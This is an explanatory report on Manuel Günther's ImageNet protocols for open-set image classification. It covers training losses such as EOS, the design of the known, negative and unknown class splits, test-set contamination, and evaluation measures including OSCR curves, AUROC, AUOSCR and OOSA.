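# Manuel Günther's ImageNet protocols for open-set classification and how to evaluate with them

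## What open-set classification asks of a classifier

Open-set classification, also called open-set recognition, is the task of sorting inputs into a fixed list of classes while rejecting every input that belongs to none of them. Ordinary image classifiers do only the sorting. A network built to read handwritten digits has ten outputs, one for each digit, so it returns a digit even when given a letter, often with very high confidence.

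Manuel Günther worked on this problem as a research associate at the University of Colorado Colorado Springs from 2015 to 2018. *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (Dhamija, Günther and Boult, 2018), whose title refers to fear of the unknown, introduced a training rule called the entropic open-set loss (EOS), which Günther's later studies keep testing. According to the University of Zurich's *(not so) Short Biography*, he also developed algorithms in Colorado for identifying faces among strangers, worked briefly in industry, and became an assistant professor in Zurich in July 2020.

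The University of Zurich's announcement of Günther's March 2022 inaugural lecture, *How Algorithms Know that they Don't Know*, gives an example from face recognition. A camera system that compares passers-by with pictures of wanted people should reject nearly everyone it films. If it always returns the closest match instead, it wrongly identifies strangers as suspects. The announcement says his methods help in "protecting innocent pedestrians from being treated as criminals".

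### Why a digit network gives a letter a high score

A classifier can give very high scores to its wrong answers. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) tested a small digit network that mislabelled only 1.69% of its test digits. The network's top score averaged 86% on handwritten characters that were not digits, 92% on characters from printed typefaces, and 91% on one kind of random noise.

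Standard testing would not have revealed this, because in closed-set classification every test image belongs to one of the classes used in training. A digit network can exceed 99% accuracy without ever being tested on a letter. The best-known image classification competition, run on the ImageNet photo collection, has the same limitation, since its test images come only from the 1,000 classes in the training data. In *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet*, a paper for the 2023 WACV computer-vision conference, Palechor, Bhoumik and Günther (2022) compare that number with the more than 100,000 classes in WordNet, the hierarchy of concepts behind ImageNet's labels.

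The trouble starts in the last step of the network. For each of its K classes the network computes a raw number, the logit. The softmax function then rescales the logits into positive scores that add up to 1. If z_c is the logit of class c, its softmax score is

y_c = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)).

No output stands for "none of these", so the K softmax scores sum to 1 even when the input fits none of the K classes. The exponential function also magnifies gaps, so a modest lead in the logits becomes a large lead in the scores. The largest score, which people often read as the network's confidence, can therefore be high for an input that belongs to no known class.

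Suppose a network knows only the digits 1, 4 and 9, and suppose its operator accepts an image only if the top softmax score reaches a threshold of 0.9. With invented logits, three images might fare like this:

| Image | Logits for 1, 4, 9 | Softmax scores for 1, 4, 9 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear 9 | 5, 6, 9 | 0.017, 0.047, 0.936 | Accepted as 9 |
| The letter g | 0, 1, 4 | 0.017, 0.047, 0.936 | Accepted as 9, wrongly |
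| The letter x | 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 | 0.27, 0.33, 0.40 | Rejected |

The scores for the x are spread out, as we would hope, and the largest is not far above one third, the lowest top score possible with three classes. The g's logits are all five points lower than those of the real 9, which could have helped identify it as unknown. But softmax scores depend only on the gaps between logits, and these are the same for both, so the g gets the same scores as the 9. Raising the threshold to 0.95 would reject both.

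Thresholding still works better than this example suggests. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that strange inputs tend to get lower top scores than proper digits, even when both scores are high. A randomly chosen digit outscored a randomly chosen handwritten non-digit about 96% of the time, and a typeface character about 85% of the time. They proposed the top softmax score as a baseline for later methods to beat.

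How good that is depends on how many errors the user can tolerate, and a method that looks fine at one threshold can be useless at a stricter one. Dhamija and colleagues trained a digit network and tested it on about 10,000 characters of Devanagari, the script used for Hindi and Nepali. When the threshold let through one Devanagari character in ten, the network accepted and correctly named 90% of the digits. When it let through only one in a hundred, that fell to under 8%. They had limited the network to two internal features so that they could plot them, which probably makes the digits and Devanagari characters overlap more than they would in a normal network.

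### Naming as well as rejecting

An open-set classifier has to produce a predicted class and an acceptance score for every image. In van den Bergh and colleagues' decision rule, the system outputs the predicted class if the acceptance score is at least the threshold θ, and "unknown" otherwise. The simplest acceptance score is the top softmax score, but the rule works with any other score too.

Out-of-distribution detection, the task most similar to open-set classification, needs only the acceptance score. The detector has to decide whether an input is unlike the training data. If it separates digits from letters perfectly, it has done its job even if it cannot tell a 3 from an 8. An out-of-distribution detector may also be meant to flag a change of appearance with no change of class, such as a familiar kind of dog in an unfamiliar style of picture. An open-set classifier should still identify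 the kind of dog in that picture.

Surveys differ on where to draw the line between open-set recognition and related tasks. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) defines open-set recognition as requiring a classifier both to name the known classes accurately and to detect the unknown ones, which separates it from novelty detection. A later survey, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024), groups open-set recognition with out-of-distribution detection, both of which have known classes to name, and identifies how researchers set up their benchmarks as the main difference between them.

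Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024) note in *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* that out-of-distribution detectors usually work when the unknown images are very different from the known classes and typically fail when the two are similar. Success at telling dogs from trucks is therefore weak evidence that a system can tell a familiar breed of dog from an unfamiliar one.

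Open-set classification also differs from classification with a "reject option", which lets a classifier decline to answer when an input is ambiguous, such as a scrawl that might be a 4 or a 9. Geng, Huang and Chen (2018) point out in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* that this option still assumes a closed set, in which the input belongs to one of the known classes and the classifier is only unsure which. An open-set digit classifier must also handle inputs such as letters, which belong to none of its known classes.

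### Known, negative and unknown classes

One remedy is to train the network on some examples it should reject. The classes in an experiment then fall into three groups. The known classes are the K classes the network learns to identify. The negative classes are used in training only as examples to reject. The unknown classes appear only in the test.

In a small benchmark of handwritten characters by van den Bergh and colleagues, the ten digits are the known classes, the letters a to m are the negative classes, and the letters n to z are the unknown classes. The network is trained on the digits and the letters a to m. The test can then include all three groups, using images that were not in the training set.

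The results should keep the two halves of the alphabet apart because a network can reject nearly every new image of a letter from a to m for two different reasons. It may have learned what digits look like, in which case it should reject n to z as well, or it may have learned only what those thirteen letters look like, in which case it may still classify a "z" as a 2. Only the score on n to z distinguishes these cases, and that score matters in real use because nobody can collect examples of everything a camera might film.

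Dhamija and colleagues argue that a network must reject infinitely many classes, while any training set contains only a finite sample of them. Training on negatives relies on that sample representing the rest. In many academic datasets for object detection it does, because the things to reject in the test are of the same kinds as those in training.

This hope failed in one of their own experiments. Training a digit network with small colour photographs as negatives didn't make it robust against letters, but training it with letters as negatives did make it robust against photographs. Their explanation is that letters share many attributes with digits, so the network must learn precisely what makes something a digit in order to reject them, while photographs are so different that learning to reject them teaches it very little. But letters can also be too similar to digits. In the benchmark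 of van den Bergh and colleagues, the letters "i" and "l" look very much like a 1, and a handwritten "g" can be impossible to tell from a 9 without context.

In their ImageNet experiments, Palechor and colleagues found the same gap on ordinary photographs. Networks trained with negative classes rejected those classes well but did worse on unknown ones. Pooling the two groups in the evaluation would have hidden the difference.

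Papers use different names for these groups. Geng and colleagues adapt Donald Rumsfeld's remark about "known knowns" and call them known known classes (the ones to name), known unknown classes (the negatives) and unknown unknown classes (those absent from training). Palechor and colleagues dropped "known unknown" as "more confusing than helpful" and wrote "negative" instead. The term is confusing because a "known unknown" class is not one of the known classes, but most people wouldn't call it unknown either, since the network trained on it. Van den Bergh and colleagues, including Günther, returned to "known unknown" in 2026. This report uses "negative" and "unknown" as defined above.

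### Three ways to train

Günther's studies compare three basic recipes, and all of them use the same loss function, the quantity that training tries to make small. For one image the loss is the sum, over all outputs c, of −t_c · log y_c, where y_c is the softmax score and t_c is a target value chosen by the experimenter. The recipes treat known images alike, with a target of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. They part ways over the negatives. For a network that knows the digits 1, 4 and 9, the targets are:

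| Recipe | Number of outputs | Target for an image of a 4 | Target for a negative image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | K = 3 | 0, 1, 0 | None; training leaves negatives out |
| Reject class | K + 1 = 4 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| EOS | K = 3 | 0, 1, 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

Plain softmax is the ordinary closed-set classifier. Any ability to reject has to come from the threshold afterwards.

The reject class adds one output for images that belong to none of the known classes. Palechor and colleagues call it the background class, Bisgin and colleagues the garbage class, and the 2026 paper the K+1 class. Because negative images usually outnumber those of any single known class, the 2022 and 2024 papers weight each class in inverse proportion to its number of training images.

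To accept or reject a test image, the evaluation in Günther's papers uses only the scores of the known classes and leaves out the score of the reject class. A low reject score doesn't identify which known class fits, and a high one already leaves little for the known classes because all the scores add up to 1.

EOS has no extra output. It trains the network to give every known class the same score, 1/K, for a negative image, because the network has no reason to prefer one class when the input belongs to none of them. The letter g from the earlier example, with scores of 0.017, 0.047 and 0.936, would have a loss of about 2.40 if it served as a negative. Equal scores would give the lowest possible loss, log 3, or about 1.10. Training therefore pushes the network toward equal scores, which gives a threshold on the top score a better chance of rejecting the next g.

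Dhamija and colleagues argued for EOS over a reject class based on how each affects the network's features, the numbers it computes just before the logits. A reject class requires all negatives, however varied, to end up in one region of the feature space. EOS lets a letter share features with a digit as long as those features are weak. They proved that, if the final layer adds no constant terms, a feature vector of all zeros minimises the EOS loss on negatives, because every logit is then zero and all scores are equal. Their digit experiment is consistent with this. For Devanagari characters, which were not used in training, the average length of the feature vector was 32 with plain softmax and 1.5 with EOS, while for digits it fell only from 95 to 50. A second loss in the same paper, Objectosphere, adds a penalty that directly enforces this difference in length.

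Van den Bergh and colleagues consider Outlier Exposure, a well-known method from the field of out-of-distribution detection, essentially equivalent to EOS except in how it weights the negative images.

The gains were large in the 2018 digit tests, which used Latin letters as negatives. At the threshold that accepted 1% of Devanagari characters, plain softmax accepted and correctly classified 8% of digits, compared with 75% for a reject class and 96% for EOS. Results were mixed on small colour photographs, where the known classes were the ten categories of CIFAR-10 and the negatives came from half of the broad categories in a related dataset, CIFAR-100. Against unknown images from the other half, EOS scored 35% and the reject class 34%, both above plain softmax at 23%. Against photographs of house numbers, however, EOS scored 43%, below plain softmax at 46%. All these networks distinguished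 only ten known classes in small, low-resolution images, so the tests did not show whether the gains would carry over to ordinary photographs from a hundred or more classes, some of them hard to tell apart.

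## Choosing known, negative and unknown classes from ImageNet

Most open-set experiments before 2022 had the same limits as those 2018 tests. Researchers usually took a small dataset meant for closed-set classification, such as MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers) or CIFAR-10, trained a network on some of the classes and kept the rest as unknowns. The three ImageNet protocols from Günther's group (P1, P2 and P3) instead use ordinary photographs and up to 151 known classes. Each protocol also controls how similar the known classes are to those the network should reject.

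### What small benchmarks leave out

*Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual set-ups, with six known and four unknown classes for MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, and 20 known classes for TinyImageNet, the hardest of the standard tests. The images are also small. CIFAR images are 32 by 32 pixels, while the networks of Palechor and colleagues use 224 by 224 crops, which have about fifty times as many pixels.

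The CIFAR+N benchmark illustrates the problem. The network learns four classes from CIFAR-10, and the test adds N unknown classes, either 10 or 50, from CIFAR-100. The known classes might be airplane, automobile, ship and truck, and the unknown ones might include bicycle, bee, porcupine and baby. A network could reject the porcupine because of its fur or a leafy background, without having learned what makes something a truck. CIFAR+N also has no negative classes, so van den Bergh and colleagues had to draw N more classes from CIFAR-100 to serve as negatives.

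Four classes are also too few to show a network what would count as a new class. For example, a network trained only on Labradors and British Shorthair cats should reject a poodle if the classes are breeds but accept it as a dog if they are species, and the training data don't show which is meant. Vaze and colleagues use this example to argue for benchmarks with many variants of one kind of thing, such as 100 species of bird, where the training data make clear how specific the classes are.

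Palechor and colleagues complain that custom splits make methods hard to compare, but a shared benchmark doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. On TinyImageNet, almost every paper had compared its new method with a plain softmax baseline that scored a random known image above a random unknown one 57.7% of the time. Vaze and colleagues traced that figure to training the networks for only 30 passes through the data. With longer training and other standard improvements, the same baseline reached 82.7%, above every published result in their comparison.

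Some researchers use random noise as the unknown input, but Bisgin and colleagues think this gives no insight into how a method handles unknown classes. Noise can also be harder to reject than real photographs. A network that Vaze and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100 was slightly better at telling known images apart from CIFAR-10 photographs (77.7%) than from noise (73.5%).

Bisgin and colleagues grant that small datasets make experiments quick, but they object that the known and unknown classes usually look so different that the task is closer to out-of-distribution detection. The 2026 experiments strengthened this objection, since the training methods that performed best on CIFAR+N no longer did so on ImageNet.

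### How the protocols divide ImageNet

The protocols take their classes from ILSVRC 2012, the 1,000-class dataset of the 2012 ImageNet competition. WordNet arranges these classes as the leaves of a tree, in which a beagle is a kind of hunting dog, which is a kind of dog, which is a kind of animal. Palechor and colleagues chose certain branches and assigned their leaves to the known, negative or unknown group to control how closely the groups are related.

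For the known and negative classes, the protocols randomly split the original training images into a training set (80%) and a validation set (20%), which is used to choose settings and decide when to stop training. The test set is the original ILSVRC validation set, with 50 images per class, because the competition's test labels were not public. The unknown classes have no training or validation images, so researchers who follow the protocols cannot tune a method on them.

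| Protocol | Group | Classes | Training images | Validation images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Known: dogs | 116 | 116,218 | 29,055 | 5,800 |
| P1 | Negative: other four-legged animals | 67 | 69,680 | 17,420 | 3,350 |
| P1 | Unknown: non-animals | 166 | none | none | 8,300 |
| P2 | Known: hunting dogs | 30 | 28,895 | 7,224 | 1,500 |
| P2 | Negative: other hunting dogs | 31 | 31,794 | 7,949 | 1,550 |
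| P2 | Unknown: other four-legged animals, including toy dogs | 55 | none | none | 2,750 |
| P3 | Known: mixed animals, plants and objects | 151 | 154,522 | 38,633 | 7,550 |
| P3 | Negative: mixed | 97 | 98,202 | 24,549 | 4,850 |
| P3 | Unknown: mixed | 164 | none | none | 8,200 |

The known classes in P1 are 116 kinds of dog, which are hard to tell apart, but the unknown classes, such as bagels, fire engines and accordions, are easy to reject. The negative classes, which range from wolves to gorillas, are more like dogs than the unknown classes are. Palechor and colleagues recommend P1 for testing out-of-distribution detectors because its known and unknown classes have so little in common.

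P2 uses only animal classes. Its known classes are hounds and a dozen terriers, and its negatives are the remaining terriers along with retrievers, setters and spaniels. Telling the known classes apart is hard because they are all hunting dogs. Rejecting unknowns is harder than in P1 because the unknown animals share features such as fur with the known ones. However, the negatives are more closely related to the known dogs than the unknowns are, so a network that has learned to reject a cocker spaniel should in principle reject a llama easily.

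P2's full class list includes eight toy dogs among the unknowns, such as the Chihuahua, the Shih-Tzu and the toy terrier, and these supply 400 of the 2,750 unknown test images. The paper's summary table describes the unknowns only as "other 4-legged animal classes". The network must accept a Yorkshire terrier and reject a toy terrier without having trained on any toy dogs. P2 is therefore harder than the table suggests, and its score does not measure how well a network tells dogs from other animals. P2 is also the smallest protocol, with about 61,000 training images, and Palechor and colleagues meant it for finding settings that would carry over to P1 and P3.

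P3 is meant to be the reverse of P1. Telling the known classes apart should be easier because they include boats, mushrooms and furniture, although 58 of the 151 are still dogs. Rejecting unknown classes should be harder because Palechor and colleagues split each of 13 branches of the tree, such as dogs, birds, cars and fungi, among the known, negative and unknown classes. For example, the Norfolk terrier is known, while the Norwich terrier, which differs from it mainly in the ears, is unknown. Toy and standard poodles are known, but the miniature poodle is a negative.

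Only 48 of P3's 164 unknown classes come from the 13 branches that also contain known classes. The other 116 come from five branches with no known class: 48 kinds of clothing, 36 reptiles, 17 hoofed animals, 12 vegetables and 3 aircraft. The class list therefore only partly supports the argument by Palechor and colleagues that out-of-distribution detectors are very unlikely to succeed on P3 because its known and unknown classes "come from the same ancestors". A single score on P3 averages over classes as different as Norwich terriers, kimonos and cobras, so a method could do fairly well by rejecting clothes and reptiles while accepting nearly every unfamiliar dog as known. It would be better to report results for the 48 and the 116 separately, which the published class list makes easy.

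### Other ways to divide ImageNet

Bendale and Boult had already run an open-set test on ImageNet in 2016. They used all 1,000 classes of ILSVRC 2012 as known classes and took their unknowns from 360 classes that were in the 2010 competition but not the 2012 one. Roady and colleagues (2020), in another early large-scale test, split ImageNet into known and unknown classes at random, so chance determined how similar the two groups were.

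The closest alternative to P1, P2 and P3 is the Semantic Shift Benchmark of Vaze and colleagues. Its ImageNet part treats all 1,000 classes as known and takes its unknown classes from a larger version of ImageNet with about 11,000 classes. Vaze and colleagues ranked the candidate classes by their total number of steps along the tree to the 1,000 known classes. From this ranking, they chose two sets of 1,000 unknown classes, "Easy" and "Hard", with the Hard classes closer to the known ones.

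The main text of the current version of this benchmark's paper gives the rule just described, which is purely semantic. Palechor and colleagues dismissed the benchmark as separating unknowns "based on *visual* and not semantic similarity", and added in a footnote that its creators do not specify how they chose the classes, but neither statement is true of the current version. In the ImageNet part, visual similarity is mentioned only in an appendix, as an observation that the Hard classes look far more like their nearest known classes than the Easy ones do.

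The total distance has a different weakness. A candidate can be far from most of the 1,000 known classes but very close to one, which is enough for a classifier to confuse the two. Vaze and colleagues avoided this problem for the benchmark's bird classes by measuring similarity to the nearest known class instead.

Their results do support the idea behind all these designs, that it matters which classes are unknown. With one standard network, a random known image outscored a random unknown one 78.7% of the time on the Easy set and 72.8% on the Hard set. Increasing the number of randomly chosen unknown classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered that percentage by only about 0.6 points.

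Bisgin and colleagues object more convincingly that making all 1,000 classes known leaves no room for large differences between known and unknown classes, and that training on the whole dataset takes a lot of computation. Neither Bendale and Boult nor Vaze and colleagues provide negatives, which rules out methods such as EOS that need them. But using all 1,000 classes has the large advantage that anyone can download a network already trained on them and test it the same day, as Vaze and colleagues did with several families of networks.

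### When an "unknown" image contains a known class

P1, P2 and P3 use distance in WordNet as a proxy for difference in appearance, but classes that are close in WordNet can look very different. For example, P3's known computers are the desktop computer, the laptop and the slide rule, and its negative computers include "web site". Palechor and colleagues acknowledge that they could define similarity only through WordNet, and that it is unclear whether their negatives also resemble the known classes in structure.

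A more damaging problem is that an image from an unknown class may also show a known one. For *In or Out?* (2023), Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein checked 400 random images from each of a dozen datasets that researchers use as unknowns for networks trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Leaving aside unclear cases, they found an object from one of the 1,000 classes in 26.9% of the images from Bendale and Boult's 360 classes, and in 41.6% of the Semantic Shift Benchmark's Hard set and 53.4% of its Easy set.

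Some of this contamination comes from overlapping labels. The Semantic Shift Benchmark has "rainbow lorikeet" as an unknown class although "lorikeet" is a known one. In other cases, a known object also appears in the picture. One photograph of a flying fox, a kind of bat, had oranges in the background, and orange is an ImageNet class. A strong network recognised the oranges with high confidence, which counted as an error. A weaker network classified the picture as a squirrel monkey, but with such low confidence that it rejected the image, which counted as correct. Contaminated tests can therefore penalise the better network. On a dataset of wildlife photographs called Species, more than 85% of the images that one strong detector was marked wrong for accepting did contain a known object.

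Bitterwolf and colleagues did not inspect P1, P2 or P3. These protocols should have fewer overlapping labels, because all their classes are leaves of the same tree and none contains another in it. Still, P3 treats "laptop" as known and "notebook" (the computer) as unknown. It also treats "bolete" as known and "mushroom" as unknown, although a bolete is a mushroom.

P1 has a similar problem. One of its "non-animal" unknown classes is the muzzle, a restraint that fits over an animal's snout, and many photographs of muzzles probably show a dog wearing one. A network that classifies the dog's breed correctly would be marked wrong. The class has only 50 of the 8,300 unknown test images, so it hardly affects the overall average. But at a strict threshold that accepts 83 unknown images (1%), muzzled dogs could account for more than half of the apparent errors. It would be worth looking at the accepted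 images before drawing conclusions from P1 at such thresholds.

### Why the networks have to start from scratch

Many image networks have been trained on ImageNet, which is a problem for protocols that take their unknown classes from it. Pretraining a network on all 1,000 classes exposes it to hundreds of labelled examples of every "unknown" class in P1, P2 and P3. Van den Bergh and colleagues trained all their networks from scratch to prevent this leakage.

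Vaze and colleagues had the same problem. One of their networks, a vision transformer, did not follow the general trend, but it had been pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet that included classes from the supposedly unseen sets. For their bird, car and aircraft tests, they pretrained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet.

It isn't clear how much such leakage helps. Bitterwolf and colleagues compared outside classes that overlap with the larger ImageNet to those that don't, and found that the effect of pretraining did not differ substantially between the two groups. But one group had only 9 classes and the other had 55. In one case, a transformer pretrained on the larger ImageNet, which has a class for fur seals, accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals as known, often classifying them as sea lions. Yet a transformer classifier for the larger ImageNet labelled 92% of the same seals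 as fur seals. Having a class in the pretraining data evidently does not ensure that a network will later reject it. But these results are weak grounds for dropping the precaution in P1, P2 and P3, where pretraining on ImageNet would expose the network to every unknown class.

The precaution excludes most current pretrained models and favours networks that can learn from little data. On P2, van den Bergh and colleagues found that a transformer scored below an older type of network, and they suggest that the protocol has too few images for the transformer. Scores on the protocols are useful for comparing training methods under equal conditions, but they provide little evidence of how well today's large pretrained models reject unfamiliar objects.

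Two methods from 2025, COSTARR and GHOST, which Günther co-wrote, were tested on pretrained networks with outside datasets as the unknowns. Such datasets must not contain objects from the known classes. For their dataset NINCO, Bitterwolf and colleagues checked each of the 5,879 images by eye for objects from the 1,000 ImageNet classes. A larger hand-curated set, ImageNet-OOD, has 31,807 images from 637 classes, according to *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025). Neither dataset includes a matched set of negative classes for training, which P1, P2 and P3 were built to provide.

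Günther has also led an effort to move beyond photographs, the University of Zurich's *OpenOSR* project, which was planned to run from July 2025 to June 2026. It started from an existing open-source toolbox of open-set and anomaly detection methods, with small and large benchmarks mostly for images. According to its project page, existing benchmarks are either too simple or highly engineered, and cover only a few kinds of input. The plan was to add other kinds of data and foundation models (large pretrained models that people adapt to many tasks), and to try the tools on real problems from outside partners. Foundation models would also have the leakage problem, because their training sets are so large that it is hard to find a class that is certainly absent from them.

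## Measuring classification and rejection together

Raising the acceptance threshold rejects more unknown images but also more known ones. A score for an open-set classifier has to capture both this trade-off and whether the known images it accepts get the right label. Dhamija and colleagues proposed a curve for this in 2018, modelled on one from face recognition. Günther's later papers build on the curve but differ in how they reduce it to a single number.

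### Two rates and a curve

Let s be the acceptance score of a test image and θ the threshold. The correct classification rate (CCR) and the false positive rate (FPR) are

CCR(θ) = (number of known images with the right label and s ≥ θ) / (number of known images)

FPR(θ) = (number of unknown images with s ≥ θ) / (number of unknown images).

Computing the FPR on negative images instead of unknown ones gives a second curve. A known image lowers the CCR if the system either mislabels or rejects it. When the threshold is low enough for the system to accept every image, the CCR equals the closed-set accuracy.

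Take a toy test with ten images. Four of the five known images get the right label, with scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.40, and the fifth gets a wrong label with a score of 0.80. The five unknown images score 0.92, 0.70, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. Lowering the threshold step by step gives:

| Threshold | Known images accepted with the right label | Unknown images accepted | CCR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
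| 0.93 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 2 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.65 | 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.55 | 3 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.35 | 4 | 3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.10 | 4 | 5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

The open-set classification rate (OSCR) curve plots the CCR against the FPR for all thresholds. In this example, the CCR rises from 0.2 to a maximum of 0.8, because one known image in five has the wrong label. Lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.65 raises the FPR without raising the CCR, since it lets in only the mislabelled image and another unknown one. To use the curve, an operator starts from the FPR they can tolerate. If that is one unknown image in five, they would set the threshold at 0.85 and get a CCR of 0.4.

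Palechor and colleagues point out that the CCR is an average over images, so it can be high even if the system never gets one class right. *GHOST* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025), which Günther co-wrote, therefore also reports the CCR for each class at a shared threshold. It found that the differences between classes become large as the threshold rises and the system rejects more unknowns.

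### The strict end of the curve

Günther's papers usually draw the FPR axis on a logarithmic scale. On a linear axis, all the rates below 0.01 fall in the leftmost 1% of the plot, too close together to read. These rates matter a great deal when a person has to check every accepted image. If a camera films 10,000 strangers a day, an FPR of 0.01 means 100 false alarms and 0.001 means 10. Palechor and colleagues also provide plots with a linear axis, for automated systems where false positives do little harm.

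Some curves stop before they reach these low rates. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so when one logit is far enough ahead of the rest, the softmax score rounds to exactly 1. If 2% of the unknown images score 1, no threshold can reject them without also rejecting every known image, and the curve ends at an FPR of 0.02. For this reason, the plain softmax network of Palechor and colleagues could not reach an FPR of 0.01 on P3, so more than 82 of the 8,200 unknown images must have scored 1. Logits have no such ceiling, and Bisgin and colleagues reached an FPR of 0.01 on P3, with a CCR of 0.21, by using the top logit of a plain softmax network as the acceptance score.

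Measurements at low FPRs also depend on very few images. On P2, an FPR of 0.001 means accepting about three of the 2,750 unknown images. If the images are independent, a count of three is compatible with a true rate between about 0.0002 and 0.003. Van den Bergh and colleagues list CCRs at an FPR of 0.0001, which is less than one image in each of the three protocols. Those figures depend on the highest-scoring unknown image, so one photograph with a known object in the background could change them. An FPR of 0.01, which corresponds to about 28 images on P2, is a safer basis for comparing methods.

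### What AUROC and macro-F1 leave out

Many papers report closed-set accuracy together with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve has the same FPR axis, but its vertical axis shows the share of known images that are accepted, whether or not they are labeled correctly. The area equals the probability that a random known image receives a higher score than a random unknown one. Hendrycks and Gimpel's 96% for digits against handwritten non-digits is an AUROC.

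In the toy test there are 25 ways to pair a known image with an unknown one, and the known image has the higher score in 18 of them, so the AUROC is 0.72. If the classifier got every label wrong but kept the same scores, the AUROC would still be 0.72, although the CCR would be zero at every threshold. Reporting accuracy alongside the AUROC would expose this extreme case. But you still couldn't tell from the two numbers whether the correctly labelled images have the high scores, and therefore how many of them would pass a strict threshold.

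Bisgin and colleagues "vigorously discourage" the use of AUROC for open-set classification and included it only to show how it misleads. In their tests, the highest AUROC on every protocol belonged to maximum-logit scoring, which uses the top logit as the acceptance score. That seems to support Vaze and colleagues, who had argued that this simple method is hard to beat. The CCRs are less clear-cut. These are the results on P1's unknown classes for a network trained with EOS, where OpenMax is an older method that adjusts the logits according to how typical an image's features are of its class:

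| Acceptance score | AUROC | CCR at FPR 0.001 | CCR at FPR 0.01 | CCR at FPR 0.1 | Closed-set accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 0.979 | 0.211 | 0.496 | 0.673 | 0.684 |
| OpenMax | 0.954 | 0.362 | 0.586 | 0.672 | 0.689 |

An operator who can tolerate a false positive rate (FPR) of only 0.001 should choose OpenMax, despite its lower AUROC. Its lead at that rate depends on about eight unknown images, but it is also well ahead at 0.01. The two methods have nearly the same accuracy, so wrong labels explain little of the disagreement with AUROC. The rankings differ mainly because AUROC averages over all thresholds, and strict ones contribute little to the average. The area under the OSCR curve has the same weakness. A CCR lead of 0.15 at every FPR below 0.01 would add only 0.0015 to the area.

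Macro-F1 is another common measure. For each class, F1 combines precision (the share of images given that label that belong to the class) with recall (the share of the class's images that get the label). Macro-F1 is the average over the K known classes and one "unknown" class. Palechor and colleagues object that each class gets its own threshold, so the same image can count as a beagle, a basset and an unknown at once. Researchers often choose these thresholds on the test set and report only the best result. The measure also requires a score for "unknown", which plain softmax and EOS networks do not produce. Finally, it treats "unknown" like any other class, although accepting a stranger as a suspect has different consequences from confusing two suspects. On P1, which has 116 known classes, "unknown" would supply one of the 117 terms in the average.

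### The dispute over a single number

OSCR curves are awkward for ranking methods or tuning settings because two curves can cross. The obvious summary is the area under the curve, AUOSCR. In the toy test it is 0.56, because in 14 of the 25 pairs of known and unknown images, the known image is classified correctly and scores higher than the unknown one. AUOSCR is zero if every known image is misclassified, and it cannot exceed the closed-set accuracy.

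Bisgin and colleagues rejected AUOSCR in 2024 for two reasons. Curves that stop early cover different ranges of FPR, so their areas are not comparable. A real system also runs at one threshold, and the area doesn't help choose it. The second objection is more serious, since the missing range at low FPR is often too small to matter much. In the 2026 experiments, for example, the curve for plain softmax on P2 reaches an FPR of 0.01 with a CCR of 0.218 but never gets down to 0.001. The missing range could change the area by 0.002 at most.

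They still needed one number to choose settings for OpenMax and other methods, so they added up the CCRs at FPRs of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. A rate that the curve doesn't reach contributes zero. That seems fair, since the only way to stay below such a rate is to reject everything. The sum gives strict thresholds far more influence than an area does. For the two rows in the table above, the sum is 2.06 for the maximum logit and 2.31 for OpenMax, the reverse of their order by AUROC.

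In the same year, Cruz, Rabinowitz and colleagues proposed a different solution in *Operational Open-Set Recognition and PostMax Refinement*, which Günther also co-wrote. Bisgin and colleagues wrote that most applications need very few false positives, whereas Cruz and colleagues wrote that most "are not security-sensitive" and can do without very low false positive rates. They also criticised the OSCR curve because choosing a threshold by its FPR requires the unknown images of the test set, which an engineer does not have before the system goes into use.

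Their measure is called operational open-set accuracy (OOSA). It starts from a weighted average of the CCR and the share of unknown images that the system rejects:

OSA(θ) = α · CCR(θ) + (1 − α) · (1 − FPR(θ)).

The weight α is usually the share of known images in the test, so that every image counts equally. The evaluator chooses the threshold θ* that gives the highest OSA on validation data, where substitute images stand in for the unknowns. OOSA is OSA(θ*) on the test data, with the threshold unchanged. In the toy test α is 0.5. If the validation data led to a threshold of 0.65, the OOSA would be 0.5 · 0.4 + 0.5 · 0.6 = 0.5, which is no better than rejecting every image. With a threshold of 0.55 it would be 0.6, the best possible.

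Wang and colleagues proposed a threshold-free measure called OpenAUC in 2022. As Cruz and colleagues restate their argument, a good measure should reward correct labels for known images, penalise the acceptance of unknown ones, be insensitive to the threshold, and be a single number. Insensitivity to the threshold is useful because different users need different thresholds, so a researcher comparing methods for all of them has no particular reason to pick one. A threshold-free measure also requires no substitute unknowns. Cruz and colleagues accept the other three conditions, but instead of insensitivity to the threshold, they require that the measure yield a threshold that works on new data.

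Günther's next papers used AUOSCR with reservations. In 2025, Rabinowitz and colleagues warned that it shares many of AUROC's problems because it combines all thresholds, "which is not how systems operate". In 2026, van den Bergh and colleagues relied mainly on AUOSCR and OOSA but cautioned that both are harder to interpret than accuracy and AUROC and should not be used alone.

AUOSCR and OOSA can give very different results, so it is useful to use both. On P2 with softmax scores, the network with a reject class scored higher than plain softmax on AUOSCR (0.685 to 0.649) but lower on OOSA (0.652 to 0.764). Its OOSA was barely above the 0.647 that a system would get by rejecting every image, since 2,750 of the 4,250 test images are unknown.

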